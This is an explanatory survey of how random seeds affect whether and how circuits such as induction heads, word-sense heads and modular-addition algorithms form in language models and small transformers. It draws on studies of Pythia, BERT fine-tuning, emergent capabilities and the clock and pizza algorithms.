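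The timing is less precise than one might expect from 154 checkpoints. Pythia has no saved checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the nine seeds agree only that the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints fell in that interval. Seeds could easily share this interval even if their timing differed, because it covers a full doubling of training, while the next one, from step 2,000 to step 3,000, covers little more than half a doubling. With the S-shaped curve from the earlier example, the largest change would fall between steps 1,000 and 2,000 for any halfway point from about step 1,000 to step 2,450. Rivière and Trott describe the full trajectories as strikingly similar, so a difference that large is unlikely, but differences of several hundred steps would be hard to see.

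### One split between layers or two

Both studies found heads in layer 3 or layer 4 of the 14M model, but this may be the same finding twice. They used the same nine runs, and in the word-sense sentences, the word that settles the noun's meaning always comes immediately before the noun. Any strong 1-back head would therefore score well as a word-sense head.

Rivière and Trott checked whether heads in the main run were simply attending to the previous word by adding words between the noun and the word that settles its meaning, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head with the highest original score, which had given 76% of its attention to the settling word, now attended mainly to the word just before the noun. The other layer 3 head still attended to "friendly". They did not repeat this check, or the experiment with disabled heads, on the other nine seeds, so the "key head" in some of those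 runs may be a 1-back head with no special role in separating word meanings.

Which head is key may also depend on the checkpoint. In the main run, disabling one of the two layer 3 heads did more damage early in training, and disabling the other did more later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". A run whose key head is in layer 4 at the end of training might have relied on a head in layer 3 earlier.

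Rivière and Trott suggest that different seeds may reach the same ability through different mechanisms. The split between layers is consistent with this but does not show it, because heads in either layer could carry out the same algorithm.

### Whether the seeds shared a data order

The training runs used the same collection of text, but in a different order for each seed. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, report reshuffling the text for each seed, and the separate datasets they released would serve no purpose if every run had used the same order. Rivière and Trott instead say that every run used an identical sequence of batches and that only the starting weights changed, but van der Wal and colleagues' account of their own runs is the better evidence.

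This correction makes the consistent timing more informative, because the PolyPythias seeds, unlike the original models, weren't trained on the same text at the same step. Something else the runs share, such as the architecture, the learning-rate schedule or the general statistics of the text, must set the approximate time at which the heads form.

Because the nine runs differed in both starting weights and data order, either or both could be responsible for the split in position between layers 3 and 4. Rivière and Trott propose looking for features of the starting weights that steer heads towards one layer or another, but these runs can't separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order. The 160M runs that vary only one of the two could.

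### Induction heads in three seeds

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained their own models for *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, whereas the 1-back and word-sense studies used models that others had trained. These were mostly small GPT-2-style models with two layers, each trained on 1 billion tokens. They tracked prefix matching, the attention part of the usual test for induction heads. They fitted three straight lines to the score over training (flat, rising and flat again) and took the first bend as the emergence point. This marks the start of the rise, so it comes earlier than the point where the score crosses a high threshold.

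They found that the emergence point depends mainly on how much text the model processes in each update:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Here *U* is the number of updates before induction heads emerge, *B* is the batch size in sequences per update, and *C* is the context size in tokens per sequence. Doubling the batch size reduces *U* by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. Across 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, including six from Pythia, model size had no significant effect on *U*. Tigges and colleagues also saw similar timing across model sizes.

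Those results came from one seed per setting, so Aoyama and colleagues trained two more seeds for six of the settings. Their results table appears to give the base-10 logarithm of the number of updates, since only that reading agrees with their equation. The table below converts the figures back to numbers of updates. Its last column compares the number of tokens between the nearest saved checkpoints with the number of tokens processed by the emergence point.

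| Batch size × context size | Average emergence point (updates) | Standard deviation across three seeds | Checkpoint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 15% | 48% |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 16% | 36% |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 7% | 19% |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 2% | 11% |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 79% |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 23% |

The training settings changed the emergence point about 25-fold, while the seeds typically moved it by 16% or less. This is good evidence that the settings matter much more than the seed, but the exact size of the seed's effect is less certain, because in every row the gap between checkpoints is larger than the measured variation. Fitting lines can place the bend between two checkpoints but can't recover the true shape of the curve there. Three seeds are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. If emergence points follow a normal distribution on the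 logarithmic scale, a 95% confidence interval for each standard deviation would extend to about six times the measured value.

Aoyama and colleagues report no failures among these 18 runs, but they did see failures when they changed the training data. In one experiment, they generated text and controlled how often a token appeared again and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens completed such a repeat, models formed induction heads unless the same token followed in only 10% or 20% of cases. The heads did not form below a certain combination of the two rates.

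They mapped this boundary with only one model for each of 60 combinations of rates, so they couldn't tell whether success near the boundary depends on the seed. The six settings they repeated all used ordinary text, where induction heads form reliably, so those runs couldn't show this either.

### Four seeds of a two-layer model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four runs of a 3-million-parameter transformer, each with different starting weights and batch order. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. Earlier work had identified the heads of the induction circuit in each run. In the table, the number before the colon is the layer, counting from 0.

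| Seed | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1 and 0:4 | 1:6 and 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0 and 0:3 | 1:1 and 1:3 |

All four runs formed the circuit, but seeds 1 and 4 produced two heads of each type, while seeds 2 and 3 produced only one of each. This is the main difference between the runs, since the head numbers are arbitrary and the heads could hardly have formed in different layers of a two-layer model. The number of heads could matter to a researcher who disables a single induction head, because a second one might partly compensate in some runs but not in others. However, the counts depend on the threshold the researchers chose, and a weaker second head might have fallen just below it.

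Wang and colleagues also compared how the models developed, using a measure called susceptibility. They made small random changes to a head's weights and checked whether the changes that harmed the model overall also made it worse at predicting a particular token. If so, the head probably helps predict that token. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, one per head. They then used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, to place tokens with similar sets of numbers close together.

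The maps looked much alike at the end of training. In each one, tokens that complete a repeated pattern lay mainly on one side, and the researchers traced this arrangement to the induction circuit. In seed 1, it appeared between steps 9,000 and 17,500 of 50,000. For the other seeds, Wang and colleagues report only that the boundaries between developmental stages differ slightly.

All four final maps have a "spacing fin", a group of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces or line breaks, as in indented code. The fin developed in two different ways. In seed 1, part of it had separated from the rest of the map by step 9,000 and later rejoined it. The same happened in seed 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4.

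This difference is hard to interpret. UMAP can distort distances. Wang and colleagues checked that the separation in seed 1 was not an artifact of their settings, but they examined the other seeds less closely. They also mapped only four checkpoints, so a brief separation in seed 3 or 4 could have appeared and disappeared between checkpoints. The missing stage is a difference in how the models' sensitivities developed, and it may or may not reflect a circuit that formed differently, because they have not found the components that produce the fin.

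### A reported failure at indirect object identification

None of these studies found a run without the heads they looked for. A possible exception involves indirect object identification, a standard task in circuit research. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to identify the name that appears only once, "Mary", as the next word.

Tigges and colleagues found three types of head in the Pythia circuit for this task. Induction heads track repetition. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name, "John". Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The original 410M model was among the fastest to learn the task, so one might expect other seeds of that size to learn it too.

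Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this task in experiments on Pythia models in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, and one of five 410M seeds reportedly never learned it. If that was seed 3 or 4, the two outlier runs at this size whose training loss spiked, the failure would be another symptom of a training run that went wrong. It would be much more interesting if it happened in one of the other eight, because a run with normal test scores would have lacked a specific ability.

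Without the seed number, neither explanation can be ruled out. Five seeds picked at random from ten would include at least one of the two outliers about 78% of the time, so an outlier would be no surprise. The saved checkpoints could also help show which explanation is right. Name-mover heads appear between about steps 1,000 and 4,000 in the original models. If the run formed the circuit normally and lost it when the loss spiked, it should have been able to do the task at some checkpoint before the spike. If it failed at every checkpoint, the circuit probably never formed, or never worked well enough to affect the answer.

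Sutter and colleagues show in their main result that looking for the missing algorithm inside the failed model is difficult. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers can match parts of its internal activity to the algorithm's steps. They then take the activity for one sentence, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They do the matching with a mathematical function, called an alignment map, that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables.

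Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps passed the test 100% of the time on language models with random, untrained weights. They also matched the algorithm for indirect object identification to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. A flexible map could therefore match the algorithm to the failed 410M run too. Using a simple map, such as a linear one, makes the test more meaningful, but only if the model stores the relevant information in that form. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. It would therefore be useful to compare seeds by how complicated the map has to be in each run, as well as by whether the model gets the answer right.

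## Small models and fine-tuned models trained many times

One of five Pythia runs reportedly never learned indirect object identification, but five runs are too few to show how often a capability fails to appear when only the seed changes. That requires dozens or hundreds of runs, which is practical only if each run uses little compute. Researchers have therefore trained small models from scratch or fine-tuned one pretrained model many times. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage of training that adapts a model to a particular task. Most of these studies tested what each run could do but did not look for the circuit responsible.

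### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind, all the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on about 93% of the answers.

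The next test used sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut: assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that ignores word order would conclude that it does. On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

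Across runs, accuracy on all the examples that test this shortcut ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the runs had split into two groups at the ends of that range, the standard deviation would have been about 25 points. The seed seems to have changed how heavily a run relied on the shortcut, with many runs in the middle.

An ordinary test can hide differences between runs, but it can also exaggerate small ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for the larger BERT-Large. Some of this variation comes from the limited number of test questions. Without that effect, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the BERT-Base runs were nearly equivalent on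 questions like those in their training data, while the BERT-Large runs did differ.

### Clusters in the weights

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these differences in the weights of the same 100 models. They blended pairs of models with weights θ_A and θ_B:

θ_α = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B, where α runs from 0 to 1.

If the loss stays low for every blend, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low-loss weights. If the loss rises partway between the models, a barrier separates them.

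Juneja and colleagues first compared the five best and five worst models on the word-order examples. Blends within either group worked well, but blending a good model with a bad one produced a barrier, even in the loss on ordinary examples. Grouping all the models by the barriers between them revealed two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammatical structure but often used it for another shortcut, such as assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it.

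A barrier can also arise just because equivalent heads or neurons are in different positions in the two models. Juneja and colleagues searched for a reordering that would line the models up better and found that the best match left every neuron in place. This is plausible for fine-tuned models, since they all start with the neuron order of the same pretrained model.

The clusters are not fully distinct, despite the barriers between them. Juneja and colleagues note that the relationship between basin and test performance is continuous, and that models near the edge of one cluster behave a little like those in the other. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), however, describes grouping the models by test performance as essentially equivalent to grouping them by basin.

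They also found two clusters when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize duplicate questions. During training, some borderline models drifted towards the larger cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, outlier models were extremely rare. The chance that a new seed leads to a different strategy therefore depends on the task.

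### Runs that never settle on a rule

McCoy and colleagues suspected that their runs would have varied even more if they had also repeated BERT's pretraining. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch instead of starting from a shared pretrained model, with 50 seeds for each training set.

The models learned to turn statements into questions by moving a helper verb such as "does" to the front. Two rules fit all the training questions. The linear rule moves the first helper verb in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the one that belongs to the main clause. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules move "does". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the hierarchical rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

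Qin and colleagues used sentences of the second kind only for testing. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on these sentences, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The training sets also contained statements for the models to copy, which strongly affected the rule the models learned. In some of these statements, a clause interrupted the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. When the researchers left out all such statements, none of the models trained with the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When the models copied only such statements, most learned it. With a mixture, the outcome depended much more on the seed.

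Many runs never settled on either rule, and their test accuracy kept swinging up and down. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as

TV = (1 / |T|) × Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|,

which is the average change in test accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. Here Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint *t*, |T| is the number of checkpoints, and checkpoints are 2,000 steps apart. Stable runs ended at 0% or 100% with every mixture, but unstable runs often ended in between. The results formed two clear clusters only when the researchers excluded the unstable runs.

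These unstable runs make it harder to define when a circuit has failed to form. The models answered familiar sentences correctly throughout training, so training as a whole had not failed. A run whose test accuracy swings between low and high values may count as a success or a failure depending on when training stops.

The seed mattered most when the training data gave mixed or weak guidance. In training sets where a clause interrupted every copied statement, models that saw fewer than five different sentence structures among those statements memorized the structures and remained stable without learning a general rule. With five to 20 structures, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

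### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) connected this variation to a debate about model size. Researchers call a capability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. They usually train only one model of each size, so a sudden improvement could come from the extra size or from a lucky seed. To distinguish these causes, Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size.

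Zhao and colleagues first tested addition, using 200 seeds for each model size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote their answers backwards, starting with the ones digit, and the problems included markers showing which digits belonged together. The second task was counting, where a model given 5 and 9 had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size. In both tasks, an answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

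The researchers trained every model until it stopped improving on the lengths it had seen, so a run that failed the longer test could still have learned its training task. In counting, for example, every one-layer model, whatever its width, was almost perfect at length 30 but failed at length 60.

None of the smallest addition models could handle 40 digits. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring cluster and a high-scoring one, and more runs scored high as the models grew. Some addition runs still failed at the largest sizes, but in counting the low-scoring cluster eventually disappeared.

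As model size increased, successful addition runs appeared abruptly, first at three layers in models with eight heads per layer and at two heads per layer in models with six layers. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. They located it by comparing each size's distribution of scores with that of the largest models and looking for a sudden drop in the difference. The three-layer figure may not be exact, because the paper's appendix lists two-layer models among those with the clearest clusters.

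When a model is just large enough to learn a skill, most training runs at that size may still fail to learn it. A researcher who trains only one model per size would then probably first see the skill in a larger model and overestimate the size it requires.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted results for the same seed number at every model size. On the counting task, results for seed 93 jumped suddenly as model size increased, while those for seed 205 rose in a nearly straight line. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each line on the graph joins separate random outcomes, and neither pattern is a property of the seed.

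### Success probability

If every run at a given size either succeeds or fails, the average score is

mean = p × (mean of successes) + (1 − p) × (mean of failures),

where *p* is the success probability, the chance that a run with a new seed succeeds. Suppose successful runs average 0.90 and failed runs average 0.05. The table shows what happens as larger models succeed more often.

| Success probability | Mean score | Commonest result |
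|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

As *p* increases from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean score rises from 0.39 to 0.56, while the most common score jumps from 0.05 to 0.90. The jump happens at *p* = 0.5 if the two clusters are equally spread out. If successful scores are more spread out than failing ones, the most common score can stay low until *p* is higher.

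Suppose a researcher trains one model at the size where *p* is 0.4 and another at the size where *p* is 0.6. There is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which would look like a sudden breakthrough. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of the opposite, where the larger model seems to have lost the skill. In the remaining 48% of cases, both succeed or both fail, and size seems to make no difference. In every case, the probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6 between the two sizes.

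An average over many seeds can also mislead. A mean of 0.45 could come from 47% of runs succeeding and the rest failing, or from every run scoring 0.45. The first pattern suggests that some runs have a working circuit and others don't, while the second suggests that every run has a partly reliable one.

In the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored above 20%. As model size increased, the fraction of successful runs and their average score usually rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped. The step from two layers to three was an exception.

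On the counting task, adding heads to four-layer models first lowered the average score and then raised it. The average among successful runs, defined here as those scoring at least 50%, rose throughout. The initial drop came entirely from a lower probability of success.

The counting results show that width can affect both a model's chance of success and the performance of successful models. This complicates the earlier conclusion in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024) that depth affects the chance of success while width improves the performance of successful models.

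### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

A common objection is that strict scoring can make gradual differences look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many apparently emergent abilities disappear under a different measure. If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right independently with probability *q*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁴⁰. This is about 1% when *q* is 0.90, 13% when it is 0.95 and 67% when it is 0.99. Seeds that differ only slightly in accuracy per digit could therefore get very different scores on whole answers.

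Zhao and colleagues tested this with a measure that has no cutoff between right and wrong:

error(f, X) = (1 / |X|) × Σ max_i L(f(x_0 … x_{i−1}), x_i), summed over the test problems *x* in *X*.

For each problem, they calculated the loss *L* of the model *f* on each token, given the correct earlier tokens. They kept only the largest loss in the sequence, because mistakes are rare and averaging over a long answer would hide a single wrong digit. They then averaged these largest losses over all the problems. The resulting error changes smoothly if the losses do.

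The addition runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where their accuracies did. The evidence was weaker for counting. Even at the size with the clearest split, only about 25% of runs failed, and their errors formed a broad bump in the distribution instead of a compact second cluster.

The clusters on the addition task therefore do not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. However, the new measure is still based on the worst token in each answer, so two runs could have very different errors even if they behaved alike on every other token.

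### Relearning multiple-choice questions

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a larger model dozens of times, so they started with pretrained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They reinitialized the 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times for each data mix.

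With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored close to 0%. With 10%, one cluster of runs scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. A score near 0% means that the model usually didn't produce a valid answer. The main difference between runs was therefore whether the model had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. This is little evidence of differences in subject knowledge, since a model can score 25% without any.

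The researchers checked the two clusters at 10% using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. They applied it to the models' loss on the MMLU questions instead of their accuracy, so strict scoring could not have caused the result. If the true distribution had only one peak, a departure this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. The training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so looking at it would not have shown that some of the models couldn't answer the questions.

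With the same 10% mix, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for only two. The extra training could explain some of the improvement.

Reinitializing the top of a trained model is also very different from pretraining a new one. All 80 runs kept the lower layers from a single pretraining run, along with any circuits already in them. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a partly reinitialized model relearns a format. Separate pretraining runs could differ from one another more or less than these runs did.

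### When failure means learning another rule

Zhao and colleagues returned to the question-formation task with 80 seeds for each setting. They trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues had, and again varied the proportion of copied statements with an interrupting clause. When the proportion reached 10%, average test accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Individual runs scored either about 0% or 80–100%. Even when every copied statement had an interrupting clause, some runs followed the linear rule.

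The researchers then set the proportion at 90% and compared model sizes. Three-layer models formed one cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Six-layer models formed two clusters, with most runs at 100% and some at 0%. The dip test again found more than one peak in the distribution of losses. Qin and colleagues had to leave out unstable runs to see clear clusters, but Zhao and colleagues do not report doing so. Their longer training may have given more runs time to settle, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

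The labels "success" and "failure" are misleading here. A six-layer model that scores 0% has learned a rule and applies it consistently, but it is the wrong rule for English. A three-layer model that scores 70% seems not to apply either rule consistently. Larger models can therefore be more dependable in that each run is more likely to apply one rule consistently, even though their worst runs score far lower than those of smaller models.

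This experiment comes closest to showing that a seed can change the algorithm, because the two rules give opposite answers on the test. But the evidence is behavioural, since Zhao and colleagues did not look for the components that carry out either rule. Other researchers have identified algorithms directly from the weights, mostly in much smaller models.

### From capabilities to attention heads

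Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, extended this work to complete pretraining runs, using all 50 from PolyPythias, and looked for the attention patterns responsible for success. They chose a single prompt for each task and counted a run as successful if its most likely next token was correct at the end of training.

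In one task, the model was given a list of numbers, then the same list without its last number, which it had to supply. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs did at both 160M and 410M parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the time still varied between seeds. Even small models learned early to do a simpler repetition task, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text. This fits the finding that induction heads consistently appear early across runs.

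Indirect object identification was less reliable. Baherwani and colleagues report that most seeds often lack this ability even at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The reported failure of one 410M run at this task is therefore less surprising, and it need not mean that the whole run went wrong.

To find out what had changed when a run succeeded, the researchers compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They proceeded as follows:

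1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and repeated the test for every head.
4. They chose the 16 heads with the largest effects, leaving out those that had merely begun to attend more to the first token, and replaced all their patterns together.

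These replacements recovered most of the improvement. For the number list, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, similar to the two parts of an induction circuit. The earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places, so most of the improvement came from learning where to attend.

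This is stronger evidence about mechanisms than a test score, but the researchers only transferred attention patterns between checkpoints of the same run. They did not try to repair a failed run with patterns from a successful one, which would first require matching heads between the two runs. A failed run might lack only the attention patterns, or it might also lack the components that use what the heads copy.

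Defining success by one prompt also hides differences between seeds. When Baherwani and colleagues tested the copying task on several prompts at 410M, only seven of the ten seeds solved all of them. One of the seven was seed 4, which had by far the worst final test scores at that size, so a run can score badly overall and still keep a particular ability.

Even among those seven, the mechanism may not have been equally general. For each prompt, the researchers listed the 16 heads that mattered most. The lists for different prompts shared ten heads in the original Pythia run but only two in seed 9, little more than expected by chance. Seed 9 may have used different heads for different prompts, though the ranking could also be unreliable when many heads have small effects.

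## Small models taken apart to compare their algorithms

A test score could distinguish the two question-formation rules, but it can't distinguish runs that reach the same correct answers by different methods. Researchers have looked for such cases in very small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, where they can write each candidate algorithm as a formula and check it against the network's weights and activations.

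### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 3 + 11 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 59. Each number enters the network as a learned list of values, its embedding, and in the runs they analysed most closely, the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles. On one such circle, the number *a* sits at the point

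(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p.

Here *p* is the modulus. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are around the circle. On an ordinary clock, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so consecutive numbers are 30° apart.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found a network that adds the two angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. For 3 + 11 it works like this:

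1. Place 3 at 90° and 11 at 330°.
2. Add the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°. The network does this by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Score every possible answer by how close its angle is to 60°. The winner is 2, which sits exactly there.

Some of the new networks used a different method, the pizza algorithm:

1. Place 3 and 11 on the circle as before, at the points (0, 1) and (0.87, −0.50).
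2. Take their midpoint, (0.43, 0.25). It lies inside the circle at an angle of 30°, half the angle of the right answer.
3. Double the angle to 60° and score the possible answers, so that 2 wins again.

The doubling matters because sums with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. All the sums in this table equal 2.

| Sum | Midpoint | Direction from centre | Distance from centre |
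|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | 30° | 1.0 |
| 3 + 11 | (0.43, 0.25) | 30° | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | (0, 0) | none | 0 |
| 5 + 9 | (−0.43, −0.25) | 210° | 0.5 |
| 7 + 7 | (−0.87, −0.50) | 210° | 1.0 |

Doubling 30° gives 60°, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is 60° again. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 3 + 11, the approximation gives an angle of about 63°, which is still nearest to the correct answer, 2. The network's ordinary layers can easily compute absolute values, whereas the clock algorithm needs the attention mechanism to multiply its inputs.

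The pizza algorithm fails on 4 + 10 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is also the centre, but 3 + 9 has a different answer. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

### Telling the clock from the pizza

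The two algorithms give each candidate answer *c* a different score:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 3 + 11, the correct answer scores 1 on the clock and 0.5 on the pizza. The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to classify networks automatically. Their "distance irrelevance" is the spread in the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if only the difference matters, as with the pizza, and higher if the difference matters little.

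A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in each input's embedding. The responses match if the network averages the embeddings, because averaging treats both inputs alike, but they generally differ if it multiplies them. A network with fixed, uniform attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a symmetricity of 99%, while one with ordinary attention had 0.85 and 33%.

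The researchers also removed all but three circles from each network's embeddings. The ordinary-attention network still got every sum right, but the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 91%. With only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts.

Most of this difference came from a changed setting, the proportion of ordinary to uniform attention, which Zhong and colleagues chose at random for each run. Runs with little ordinary attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with a lot mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Because the proportion varied between runs, these experiments can't show how often a new seed alone would switch the algorithm. They suggest that networks near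 the transition can be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

Many runs fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of those networks for later work.

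### Whether they are really one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that researchers have mistaken two versions of one algorithm for two algorithms. They compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers from 0 to 11 that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11. Of these, only 2 also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so the two remainders are enough to identify it.

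A modulus of 59 is prime, so it has no such smaller divisors. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace exact lists with "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that are neighbours on one of the network's circles. At frequency 17, for example, 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. A neuron with this frequency responds to a stretch of neighbours, so it narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and the right answer is the number these sets share.

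A network needs few frequencies to do this. The theorem in McCracken and colleagues' paper implies that, for a modulus of 59, a network using four frequencies chosen at random would have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

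The theory also implies that networks from different runs are more alike than their frequencies suggest. When the modulus is prime, two networks that use different frequencies arrange the same numbers around the circle in different orders, and renumbering the inputs makes their neurons look alike. McCracken and colleagues tested their description on networks with one to four layers, trained with many settings and seeds. They replaced neurons with simple fitted waves, usually without reducing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first.

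Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the clock arises naturally at all. They used one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each, they plotted the combined inputs of all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency, for every pair of numbers. The points filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in both networks. If the clock network had already added the angles, its points would have formed a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum in the same place.

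They did find a different shape in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Those points formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions here. So changing the architecture altered the geometry, though not from clock to pizza.

In their reply, McCracken and colleagues accept that different circuits may carry out their general procedure, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. Whether to count those circuits as one algorithm is partly a choice about how much detail to include. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues instead make the empirical claim that the supposed clock circuit computes the same thing as the pizza circuit at the stage where the two should differ.

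Much of the second dispute is about which stage of the computation to examine. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the inputs to the neurons after attention, while Zhong and colleagues classified networks by their final scores. A shared disc doesn't by itself explain why one network's scores depended so much more than the other's on the distance between the two numbers being added. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points to a gap in the explanation between these stages, because Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the layer's outputs for every input, without working out how its neurons produced them.

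Even if every network follows the same general procedure, the more detailed pizza formula remains useful because it predicts which sums fail when a network has only one circle left, and a description of the general procedure does not.

### Choosing from a family of solutions

The seed's effect is clearer in a related task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example was the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Given two shuffles, the network had to output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing both.

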